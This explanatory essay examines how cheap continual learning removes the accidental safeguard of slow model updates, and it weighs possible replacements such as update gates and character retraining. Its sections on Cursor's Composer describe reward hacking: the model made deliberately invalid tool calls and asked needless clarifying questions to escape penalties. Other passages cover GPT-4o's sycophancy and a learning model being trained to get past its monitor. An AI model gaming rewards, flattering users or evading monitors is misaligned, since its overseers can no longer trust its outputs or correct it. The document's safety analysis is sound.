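# How cheap continual learning removes an accidental AI safeguard, and what oversight could replace it

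## How language models are trained, frozen and released

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have mostly released their models in a fixed state. They train a model, stop changing it, test it and put it into service, where it stays the same until a successor replaces it. A system with continual learning instead keeps changing after release because of what happens during use, and the changes last. They may be stored in the model itself or in notes kept alongside it.

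### Training

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence: "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained model fills the gap more or less at random. Training software then slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, and after millions of sentences the model tends to guess "right", "around" or "back". Each weight sets how strongly one unit of an artificial neural network influences another, and together the weights determine how the model behaves. The model predicts tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

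Pretraining, the first and largest stage, applies this exercise to an enormous body of text. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text in the training corpus. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

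Post-training turns the base model into one people can use. Part of it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as a collection of radiological images. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some and penalises others, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. When the scores come from people's preferences, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. For mathematics and code, developers can often use a program to check the answers.

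Safety training uses the same tools to shape a model's behaviour, such as by making it refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic says the post-training of Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, aimed to produce an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in "Claude's constitution", which the company publishes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2026) points out in an essay, *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*, that the tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do.

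Developers save copies of the weights during training. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint, and more than one product can be built from it. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, built both Composer 2 and its successor, Composer 2.5, from the same checkpoint, Moonshot's open-source Kimi K2.5.

### Freezing, testing and release

To freeze a model, the developer just stops training and keeps the last checkpoint. Evaluators then test that checkpoint, and the company deploys it, or makes it available for use. The Oxford essay describes this sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and illustrates it with an imaginary coding assistant named CodeBot. Its developers train CodeBot on code up to some cutoff date, freeze the weights, test for safety and ability, and release it. Programmers use the same CodeBot for months. Eventually the developers collect feedback, then train, test and release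 a second version.

The four arrows simplify the real process. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so they do a lot of evaluation before the final freeze. Outsiders also have trouble telling when a company has replaced one frozen model with another, because companies disclose little about how often they change the weights behind a product name.

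The public usually uses a system, which is one or more models plus the software around them. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that connects several models to a chat window, web access and other components. A developer can also release one model in several forms. In June 2026, Anthropic evaluated and released a single new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had extra safeguards that block work in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, had the relevant safeguards lifted.

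### What a chat leaves behind

A frozen model can still appear to remember what its user said ten minutes ago, because the software feeds it the conversation so far along with each new message. The model then predicts a continuation of all that text. The stretch of text a model can process at once is called its context window. Some windows are very large. Google's older Gemini 1.5 Pro could hold roughly two million tokens, or about 25 novels, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. A session is the interaction that takes place within one context window. A new session starts with a new window, which contains only what the software loads into it.

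The common statement that the model does not learn from your chat is true in the fairly exact sense that its weights stay the same while you talk. Praising or scolding the model does not change them. But the product may store facts about you in a separate database and use them in later sessions, and the provider may keep the conversation and train a later model on it.

ChatGPT "improves by further training on the conversations people have with it" unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. On personal plans, sharing is on by default, and switching it off covers only new conversations, as OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on* explains. If people who have opted out click thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation. Training is off by default for business customers and for programmers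 who use the models through OpenAI's programming interface.

Anthropic also treats consumers and commercial customers differently. According to its *Data usage*, it trains new models on consumers' chats and coding sessions when the user's setting allows it, but by default does not train on what commercial customers send to its coding assistant, Claude Code. It keeps consumers' data for up to five years if they allow training and for 30 days if they refuse. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, a user who deletes a chat keeps it out of future training, but the data remains in training runs already under way and in models that have finished training.

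A conversation can eventually influence a model's weights. The company stores it, adds it to a training set with many others, and trains a new checkpoint, which it tests before anyone outside the company uses it.

### Four places for learning

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (May 2026), Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues sorted AI systems into levels CL0 to CL3 by where the effects of experience accumulate.

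| Level | Where the change sits | How long it lasts | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system (CL0) | Nowhere | Every query stands alone | A model answering unconnected questions |
| In-context (CL1) | The context window | Until the session ends | An ordinary chat; an agent working through one task |
| Storage-based (CL2) | A store outside the model | Across sessions | Chatbot memory; saved skills; document retrieval |
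| Parameter-based (CL3) | The weights, or the agent's own architecture | Across sessions | Further training on users' reactions |

A frozen model's weights do not change as people use it. A frozen system, in this scheme, is stricter, because not even the previous message in a conversation can affect the next reply. Most products that run on frozen models are therefore not frozen systems, and a chatbot with its memory feature switched on is a frozen model inside a system that learns. A system can also combine levels, and both storage and weight changes can apply to one user or to everybody.

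*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark that measures whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps, using software tools) get better with experience, puts the lasting kinds into one line of notation:

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n)$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the weights after $n$ updates, $s_n$ is whatever the system keeps outside the weights, and $e_n$ is the experience available to learn from. $U_n$ is the procedure that turns these into the next state. If the model is frozen, $\theta$ stays fixed and only $s$ changes, which is storage-based learning. Learning in the weights changes $\theta$. The equation leaves out learning within a session unless something saves the result before the session ends.

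Researchers define continual learning differently. Pacchiardi and colleagues include even adaptation within a session. The Oxford essay reserves the term for changes to the weights and treats memory features as lookup. *Continual Learning in Transition*, a survey by Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), takes a position between these two. Its key distinction for anything that happens after release is persistence, so extra computation that improves one answer but leaves the system unchanged does not count. This middle definition is the most practical. It covers changes to both external memory and weights, and requires only that they outlast the session. By that standard, test-time training, in which software updates some weights while the model processes an input, counts only if the system keeps the update.

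The external store can be more than a lookup table. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights received verdicts on its work and later corrections, and kept them in an external memory. It then solved 22 of 84 tasks it had previously failed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) separately arrives at a threefold division into context, parameters and memory. However, it classes methods that rewrite an agent's prompt as context, while Pacchiardi and colleagues class systems that repeatedly edit their own context as storage.

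### One correction, followed through

Suppose a programmer tells CodeBot to install software packages with pnpm instead of npm, two tools that do much the same job.

If CodeBot is frozen, the correction affects only the reply to that message, and the programmer has to repeat it with every new request. CodeBot has learned nothing that anyone could inspect or delete, though the provider may well have a log of the exchange.

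With in-context learning, CodeBot uses pnpm for the rest of the session, and the programmer can scroll up to see exactly where the instruction came from. The effect ends when the session ends, or sooner. In Claude Code, for example, compacting a long conversation to save space can drop an instruction that the user gave only in conversation. A transcript may remain after the session. Claude Code keeps transcripts in plain text on the user's machine for 30 days by default, so that the user can resume an old session. The transcript does not affect new work until someone resumes that session.

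Storage-based learning keeps the correction for later sessions. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two ways of doing this in Claude Code. The programmer can write standing instructions in a file, or the assistant can write its own notes, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory and switches on by default. A request to "always use pnpm, not npm" goes into those notes. At the start of every session, the software loads the first 200 lines of the notes' index file, or the first 25 kilobytes if that is less, and the assistant opens more detailed files when it needs them. The notes are text files on the programmer's machine. The programmer can read, correct or delete them, and a colleague on another computer does not get them. The notes don't change the model's weights. The model treats them as context, so it may occasionally fail to follow them.

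Cursor's Composer model is already a commercial example of learning in the weights. In March 2026 Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, how Cursor retrains the model on users' reactions and ships the result as often as every five hours. In such a system the programmer's correction is one small signal among billions of tokens of other people's work. It may make pnpm slightly more likely for every user of the next checkpoint, or it may have no effect. Any effect outlasts the session, but no line of text records it. Only the company can inspect the weights, which are just numbers, and according to the Oxford essay nobody knows how to reliably remove a particular learned pattern from them. The company can return to an older checkpoint, but that also discards everything useful the model has learned since.

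### New versions and fine-tuning to order

Developers already change models' weights after release. Cursor made Composer 2.5 from the same base as Composer 2, using harder training tasks and new training methods, and released it under a new name. Businesses can also adjust Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform using low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model unchanged and trains a small layer of extra weights on top. According to Transformer, each add-on needs about as much memory as one short iPhone video. Once trained, the customized model stays fixed like any other.

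Pacchiardi and colleagues don't count either case as continual learning, because neither involves continuous and autonomous adaptation to experience. These changes begin when a development team decides to build a successor or a customer places an order, whereas a continually learning system changes as a result of being used.

Older research did not make this distinction. Beginning with work in 1989 on networks trained on one task after another, it focused on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of new training to overwrite what a network already knew. Forgetting can happen between any two rounds of training, whoever ordered them, so Hou and colleagues treat a company's succession of model versions as a continual-learning problem. This makes sense for studying forgetting, but the narrower definition is more useful for describing what users encounter after release.

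Composer is a borderline case of continual learning. It qualifies because users' reactions drive every round of training and the rounds are routine. It could also be described as a rapid series of new versions, since each checkpoint is frozen while it serves users and Cursor runs tests before replacing it. The clearest difference from the ordinary CodeBot is the update interval, the time between one change to a deployed system and the next. This interval is months for CodeBot and has fallen to about five hours for Composer, while a note in Claude Code's memory takes effect when the next session starts.

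## What slow and costly updates have prevented

When a new version of a model takes months to prepare, people have months to find out what is wrong with the current one. AI companies updated their models rarely because retraining was slow and expensive, not to allow time for finding problems. But the wait has limited how far a deployed system could change before a human looked at it. An accidental safeguard is a limit like this one, which results from cost or delay and which nobody chose as a safety measure.

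### Five limits that came with the delay

Slow updates have limited how many times companies can optimise a model on live users' reactions. This training favours whatever earned a good reaction, which can include flattery. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Five rounds give a model much less opportunity to learn from users' reactions than a thousand would.

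People have also had time to notice a fault before the next round of training. The detection time is the time between a harmful change going live and someone noticing it. If this time is shorter than the update interval, the company can fix the fault before training on conversations it has affected.

Everyone has used the same version of a model, and testers could test that version. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a government institute evaluates a fixed model, and its report stays valid until the next discrete update. If one user reports a problem, others can try to reproduce it on the same weights.

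AI models have not retained what happened in earlier sessions, so whatever went wrong in a conversation usually ended with it. Samuel Knoche, in *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* (2026), compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which patients keep their old memories but cannot form new ones. Microsoft used this forgetting deliberately in February 2023, after finding that very long chats confused the model behind its Bing search engine. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced a cap of five exchanges per session, after which the software cleared the context.

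Finally, companies have released numbered versions, so they can trace a problem to a particular version and restore an earlier one. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* states that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot and that updates get new IDs. A customer who gets worse results after switching IDs therefore knows what changed. This commitment covers the weights and configuration, but the request routers, safety filters and other surrounding software can change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

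Companies also have safeguards that they built deliberately. They curate training data, for instance by removing exercises that reward bad behaviour, and they test models before release. In spring 2025 OpenAI put each candidate model through automated tests, hands-on sessions with experts, safety evaluations and a trial with a small number of users. These safeguards don't depend on retraining being expensive. If retraining became free, a company could still use its tests and data rules, but it would have no practical reason to wait three months.

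However, the deliberate safeguards depend on the accidental one, the slow pace of updates. OpenAI's experts spend "significant time" with each new model before launch, which nobody can do between updates five hours apart.

### The argument and its premises

The case for worrying about cheap continual learning has four premises:

1. The delay between updates limited harm.
2. The limit was a by-product of cost and technical difficulty.
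3. Cheap learning removes the delay, and so removes the limit.
4. Nothing replaces the limit automatically.

If all four premises are true, someone has to deliberately build a replacement safeguard, or users will have none. Each premise is roughly right but needs some correction.

### Update interval against detection time

The delay could matter because it affects how many further updates go live before anyone notices a harmful change. Suppose updates go live at intervals of $T$ and a harmful change in one of them takes time $d$ to detect. The number of further updates that go live in that time is $d/T$, rounded down.

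Suppose people take three days to notice a fault. With quarterly updates, $T$ is about 91 days, so they catch the fault 88 days before another update can build on it. With an update every five hours, the fastest pace Cursor has reported for its Composer model, about 14 updates build on the fault before people notice it ($72/5 = 14.4$).

OpenAI needed roughly three days to recognise that a GPT-4o update had made ChatGPT sycophantic, and subtler faults would probably take longer. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and at first affected 0.8% of requests to one model. Early complaints looked like normal variation in user feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed a fix on 4 September. A model updated every five hours would have gone through 144 updates in those 30 days.

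Frequent changes also make it harder to find the cause of a problem. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* covers three harmful product changes from March and April 2026. The first two overlapped, and the third came within a week of the second being fixed. The second contained a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning from a session. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of testing, and lasted 15 days. Because each change affected different users on a different schedule, the combined effect looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. These were ordinary software faults, and the models' weights stayed the same. They are evidence about how quickly people notice and trace a problem, and tracing would presumably have been harder if the weights had also been changing several times a day.

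A model updated quarterly gets 4 updates in a year, and one updated every five hours gets about 1,750. Suppose each update shifts some trait, such as how readily the model agrees with people. If every update pushes the trait by $b$ in the same direction, the total shift after $n$ updates is $nb$. If the shifts are independent and random, with average zero and typical size $\sigma$, many cancel out, and the typical total is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$.

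| Illustrative shift over one year | 4 updates | 1,750 updates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent push of $b$ per update | $4b$ | $1{,}750b$ | About 440 |
| Random change of size $\sigma$ per update | $2\sigma$ | About $42\sigma$ | About 21 |

A high update rate is much more dangerous when the training signal is biased, for example when a reward slightly favours agreeable answers, than when it is only noisy.

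The table assumes that every update is the same size, which makes the argument look stronger than it may be. An update based on five hours of data may well move the model less than one based on three months. If it moves the model about 1/440 as far, frequent updates cause no extra drift, because the consistent push adds up to the same yearly total at both speeds and the random changes come to about $0.1\sigma$, less than under quarterly updating.

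Even then, two problems remain that the table does not show. A shift spread over 1,750 tiny steps is hard to detect in a test that compares each version with the one before it. Each round also trains on conversations with the model that the previous round produced, so a bias can reinforce itself.

The worry that machines will act too fast for people to correct them is much older than language models. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, discussed checkers programs that could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training. He feared that "the very slowness of our human actions" might cancel out our control of machines, because criticism would come long after it was relevant. In one of the paper's examples, the owner of a bottle factory set to maximum output goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

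A long interval between updates does not guarantee that people will catch a fault in time. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025. The company noticed but was not especially alarmed. After GPT-5.4 came out and used the word even more, OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. The reward had tended to give higher scores to answers with creature words. The habit had also spread to conversations without that personality, and model-written text containing goblins had entered later training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by the time OpenAI found the cause, and it was released with the same habit.

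The goblins were harmless, but the case shows that the first premise needs correcting. People have to find the cause of a fault, which can take months longer than noticing it, and they have to do so before the next training run starts, well before the next release. Slow updates limited harm from faults that people could notice and explain before that run.

### How accidental it was

Developers originally froze models mostly for technical and economic reasons. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) attributes the fact that current language models are largely static to catastrophic forgetting. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with new, but Transformer describes retraining a model on everything it already learned, plus the new material, as expensive and slow. Knoche adds that providers save money by processing many users' requests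 together through the same weights, and would lose that saving if every user had different weights.

Developers also stopped training their systems partly out of habit. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) lists many game-playing and control systems that were trained and then left fixed, including AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The rules of Go don't change during a match, so there was little need for AlphaGo to keep learning. The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning also encouraged developers to stop, since it treats learning as a search that ends once a best strategy is found.

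Still, people in the field knew that freezing had safety benefits. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016 after Twitter users took less than a day to teach it to post abuse. Transformer calls freezing "a good thing" for current models, because malicious users could otherwise make them racist and even well-meaning users could make them forget their original training.

Some of today's delay comes from the checks. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is lost certification, and that computing time is secondary. A released model accumulates benchmark results, integration tests, reports from people who tried to make it misbehave, and increasingly an external sign-off. All of these refer to one exact set of stored numbers, so someone has to redo the work if the numbers change.

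The second premise therefore explains how the delay arose better than it explains why it persists. But certification does little to slow updates if people can get around it. *In-Cell Learning* itself proposes a way to update a model's weights in sequence while the released file stays the same. A sign-off that names the file would still match it, even if the sign-off no longer described the model's behaviour.

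### What cheap learning takes away

Different kinds of continual learning remove different parts of the safeguard. The table compares Composer's approach with adding a memory feature to a frozen model and with updating weights separately for each user.

| Limit | Shared weights, frequent retraining | Frozen weights with memory | Separate weights for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few rounds of optimisation | Lost | Kept for the weights, but notes can change every session | Lost |
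| Time to notice a fault | Mostly lost | Lost for faults in the notes | Lost |
| One shared version | Kept for a few hours at a time | Kept for the weights only | Lost |
| Sessions that forget | Mostly kept | Lost | Lost if the updates persist |
| Versions to restore and blame | Kept, with many more suspects | Kept for the weights; notes need their own history | Possible, at a high storage cost |

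The right-hand column describes the most worrying case, which is still limited by high costs. Knoche expects the first uses of learning in the weights to come where a company can compute updates separately and share them among many users. Businesses willing to pay for a model trained on their own code and documents might come next.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay posted in June 2026, distinguishes bounded updates, which keep a system within some distance of the version that testers examined, from unbounded updates, which let it move arbitrarily far. According to the essay, AI companies are somewhat unlikely to give the public access to systems whose updates are both unbounded and impossible to read. They might instead keep such systems mostly in-house and release snapshots only as fast as they can test them.

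This would preserve the update interval, but as a policy that a company could abandon. The essay expects developers of open models to release unbounded learners once the technique is widespread. If those learners are much more capable, commercial developers will be under pressure to follow. The third premise is therefore too strong as usually stated. Cheap learning removes the need to wait, but whether companies still wait depends on what they gain by waiting.

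### The last-mover advantage

Safety work has so far been the last thing done to a model before people use it. Pretraining may give a model dangerous knowledge and bad tendencies, but developers then train it to refuse certain requests, test it and correct the problems they find. Training ends there, so it can't later undo their work. The June essay calls this benefit the last-mover advantage.

With continual learning, the last influence on the system is whatever it encounters in use. Most of that comes from people trying to get a job done who have no particular interest in safety. The essay compares this with how jobs change people: someone who bills by the hour can become less honest about how they spend their time, and someone in sales often gets better at manipulating people.

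Continual learning could weaken the protection developers get from leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data. A frozen model may still come across that material in a session, but it can absorb only a limited amount there. A system that keeps what it learns could collect the missing knowledge over many sessions. A malicious user could also present harmful examples one by one, which is harder to detect than submitting them to a fine-tuning service, where the provider's filters check the whole dataset at once.

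Monitoring has a similar weakness. Some developers plan to have a trusted model watch a more capable one and flag suspicious outputs. If the more capable model learns from the monitor's scores, it is in effect being trained to get past the monitor.

The essay suggests that developers repeat a small amount of character training, which instils the values and manner they want, before each daily redeployment, so that their training is again the last to shape the system. A company could also prevent the system from learning from any output that a monitor rejects, or store what it learns as text, which a filter can inspect. All of these measures would have to continue for as long as the system keeps learning.

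The advantage was never complete, because customers could already fine-tune some models after safety training, and instructions in the context window could change how a model behaved. But an instruction affects only the sessions that contain it.

### Whether a replacement appears by itself

The fourth premise is the best supported. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) notes that even well-intentioned updates can cause forgetting and loss of alignment, where the model no longer behaves as its developers intended. Without a guarantee established in advance, an updated model therefore needs a complete re-evaluation before anyone uses it where safety is critical. Quarterly updates would require four re-evaluations a year, and updates every five hours would require about 1,750. Cheaper training does not by itself reduce the cost of each evaluation.

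Regulation will not automatically replace this safeguard. The legal publication Lawfare points out that test-time training could give a model a new ability, such as conducting a cyberattack, or bring back behaviour that the developer had removed. Either could happen after release, and the rules for AI are still being developed.

Users' complaints come closest to an automatic replacement for this safeguard. Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking, or scoring well on the training signal without doing what it was meant to measure, is harder to get away with in live use. A simulated test records a successful hack as a higher score, but a programmer whose code doesn't work gets annoyed, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". The argument is good when users dislike the fault, but complaints give no protection against flattery or other faults that users enjoy.

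### The case for learning faster

Slow updates also delay repairs. OpenAI had to suppress the goblins in GPT-5.5 with an added instruction because the model's training had begun before the company found their cause. A company that retrained every few hours could have started removing the habit the same day.

The June essay lists as a possible benefit of continual learning that developers could quickly retrain a system that misbehaves in a new situation. This might be a more robust fix than rewording the system's instructions. The essay also includes the caveat that a method good at teaching new skills may not be as good at teaching better behaviour.

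Updating quickly may even make each update safer. Jackson and colleagues want their training data to come from the version of the model they are about to train, because they say older data makes training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. By this reasoning, a company that collected users' reactions for three months and then trained on them all at once might do more damage per update than one that updated more often.

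Conventional software gives some reason to think that frequent updates can be safe. *DORA 2025*, an article about a long-running series of reports on software teams, cites the finding that the best performers could deploy hundreds of times a day with lower failure rates. The comparison is limited because programmers can read a change to ordinary code before it goes live and reverse that one change afterwards, while nobody can yet do either reliably with an update to a model's weights. Teams that deploy often may have lower failure rates because they had already invested in good tests.

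Behdin and colleagues go further and deny that a fixed system is the safer choice. As the world changes, a fixed system either gets worse or needs human intervention, and both carry risks. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed controller eventually fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. But they limit their position to cases where a reward signal exists "and can be trusted". A pendulum's position is easy to measure, but users' approval of a chatbot is a much less trustworthy signal, which is the main reason to doubt that their conclusion applies to chatbots.

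A company can also repair a model quickly without fast learning. OpenAI dealt with GPT-4o's sycophancy by restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours and involved no new training. Faster learning shortens the time between finding a fault and training it away, but not the time it takes to find the fault, and it lets more updates build on the fault before it is found. A company can get many of these repair benefits by keeping good earlier versions ready while still updating its models slowly.

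### Systems that never had the delay

The GPT-4o episode shows that slow updates don't necessarily prevent bad releases, since a harmful update reached the public despite a slow process and several kinds of testing. It doesn't refute the whole argument, because the accidental safeguard works after a bad release, by limiting how much further training takes place on top of it before someone steps in.

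Open-weight models are a more serious exception. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and train away the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies. These models never had the last-mover advantage. Some of the other limits did apply, because a downloaded file stays the same until someone deliberately changes it, and people can compare an altered copy with the original. The argument that cheap continual learning removes a useful delay therefore applies mainly to models that a company hosts and updates itself.

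Recommender systems, which choose what people see on social media, have learned continuously for years. Transformer treats them as a rough precedent and quotes Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, who warns that a rapid, personalised feedback loop into a company's AI system risks dystopian outcomes. Given companies' present incentives, he would rather they did not offer continual learning to the masses at all. Behdin and colleagues also note that a system that repeatedly suggests certain content changes its users' preferences and then learns from those changed preferences.

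Some systems that learn continuously have worked well. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced one that matches drivers with riders and updates itself from the results. It brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year and improved pickup times. Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global launch they ran extensive experiments in which the live service switched back and forth between the old method and the new one. Their problem was also narrow, because the worst the system could learn was to send the wrong driver, whereas a language model can learn to say almost anything to its user.

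## Changing the weights after release

A company can change a deployed model's weights by retraining it on users' reactions, updating it while it reads an input, or adding a small set of extra weights for one customer. Companies have already used retraining on reactions in commercial products. Updating a model while it reads is still mostly a research method. Small sets of extra weights are common, but companies usually don't change them after training.

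### Cursor's Tab model

The first model Cursor retrained on live use was the one behind Tab, a feature that predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, to be accepted by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the model runs whenever someone types a character or moves the cursor, more than 400 million times a day.

Wrong suggestions distract people, and sometimes the code so far gives no clue to what the programmer will do next. Cursor therefore wanted a model that stays silent when it is likely to be wrong. In a simplified version of its reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

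$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is above 25%, so training favours suggestions above that threshold and suppresses the rest. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and whether it leads to further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

Cursor turns these rewards into weight changes with a policy gradient method, which rests on this standard result:

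$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $J$ is the average reward, $s$ is the situation (the state of the programmer's code), $a$ is what the model does, and $R$ is the reward. $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ does $a$ in that situation. Moving the weights in the direction given by the last term makes $a$ more likely. A positive reward pushes the weights in that direction, and a negative reward pushes them the other way.

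The average has to cover actions the model took with its current weights. After an update, the old data comes from a model that Cursor no longer wants to train, so the company has to release the new checkpoint to collect fresh data. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported that releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours, and they saw room to make this much faster. The method therefore creates pressure to update often.

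That pressure has limits, because engineers can correct for slightly old data. PPO, a common method covered in the survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), weights each example by how much more or less likely the new model is to produce it than the old model was, and caps the effect.

The retrained Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them. So users accepted about as many suggestions as before ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$) and dismissed far fewer.

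### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer does longer jobs than Tab. It reads files, runs commands and edits code on a programmer's instructions. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments, which can copy a computer quite faithfully. The person directing the work is much harder to simulate, and for Jackson and colleagues this is the main attraction of training on real use. Their cycle has five steps:

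1. Software in the editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, across billions of tokens of interaction.
2. Cursor's data systems convert those responses into rewards.
3. Training software calculates an adjustment to all of the model's weights and applies it.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant regressions, or things the new version does worse.
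5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint, and it starts producing data for the next round.

Step 4 is an update gate, a check that a changed system must pass before the change reaches users. Jackson and colleagues describe it as a way to avoid making the product worse and mention no separate safety test.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users. The retrained model's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the number of retraining cycles behind these figures. The results support the claim that live retraining improves the product, but don't show how fast the improvements add up.

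### Two exploits in Composer's reward

Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards without doing better work. It reads files and runs commands through tool calls, which are structured requests that other software carries out. Cursor at first discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer then learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail.

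A simple calculation shows why this worked. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. An honest attempt with a 30% chance of success has an expected reward of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$. A broken call drops out of the training data and contributes nothing, which is better than −0.4. Cursor fixed the fault by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other exploit was to ask clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid any penalty for bad code by asking a question instead of making a risky edit. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward function discouraged it from asking too often. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

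Both exploits work like Tab's reward for silence. The model has an option that earns zero reward, and training favours it whenever the alternatives have a negative expected reward. Cursor designed that option for Tab and chose the 25% threshold, whereas Composer's came from a data-cleaning rule and a gap in the reward. Any component that records, filters or scores user behaviour can create another such gap, and it is hard to know in advance whether user reactions will expose it.

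Longer tasks may slow this cycle down. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, users usually reacted within an hour of Composer suggesting an edit. They expect future agents to work in the background and get user feedback only every few hours or less often. But that feedback would be clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work. The company was also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations or types of work.

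### Titans: a memory made of weights

Test-time training trains a model on the input itself, so it doesn't need feedback from anyone. According to *Select-TTT* (2026), the method began in computer vision, where it helped models adapt to images unlike their training data. Language researchers mainly want to use it for very long texts.

Most language models are transformers, which alternate attention layers with MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks. Attention layers use earlier tokens, so the computation per token grows as the text gets longer. MLP blocks store much of what the model learned in training and normally stay fixed after release. In test-time training, some weights change to hold a compressed version of the text. Researchers call these fast weights, while the slow weights are the ones that stay fixed. *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction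 explicit.

Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, gave a language model a small extra neural network to serve as long-term memory. The model turns each token $x_t$ into a key $\mathbf{k}_t$ and a value $\mathbf{v}_t$, roughly a label and the content to file under it. Given the key, the memory $\mathcal{M}$ should return the value. Its error is

$$\ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert \mathcal{M}_{t-1}(\mathbf{k}_t) - \mathbf{v}_t \rVert^2$$

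and two equations update it:

$$S_t = \eta_t S_{t-1} - \theta_t \nabla \ell(\mathcal{M}_{t-1}; x_t)$$

$$\mathcal{M}_t = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{M}_{t-1} + S_t$$

- $\mathcal{M}_t$ is the memory's weights after token $t$.
- $\nabla\ell$ is the gradient, which measures how the error would change if each memory weight moved slightly. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni treat it as surprise, because it is large when a token does not fit what the memory already holds.
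- $\theta_t$ sets how strongly the new surprise counts. In these equations it is a step size and does not stand for the model's weights.
- $S_t$ is the change made to the memory. It includes part of the previous change, an effect known as momentum, so that tokens just after a surprising one also leave a mark.
- $\eta_t$ sets how much of the previous change carries over. A value near 0 drops it, which is useful when the subject changes.
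- $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the decay. At 0 the memory keeps everything, and at 1 it erases what it held.

The values of $\eta_t$, $\theta_t$ and $\alpha_t$ depend on the token. The model learns in ordinary training how to set them.

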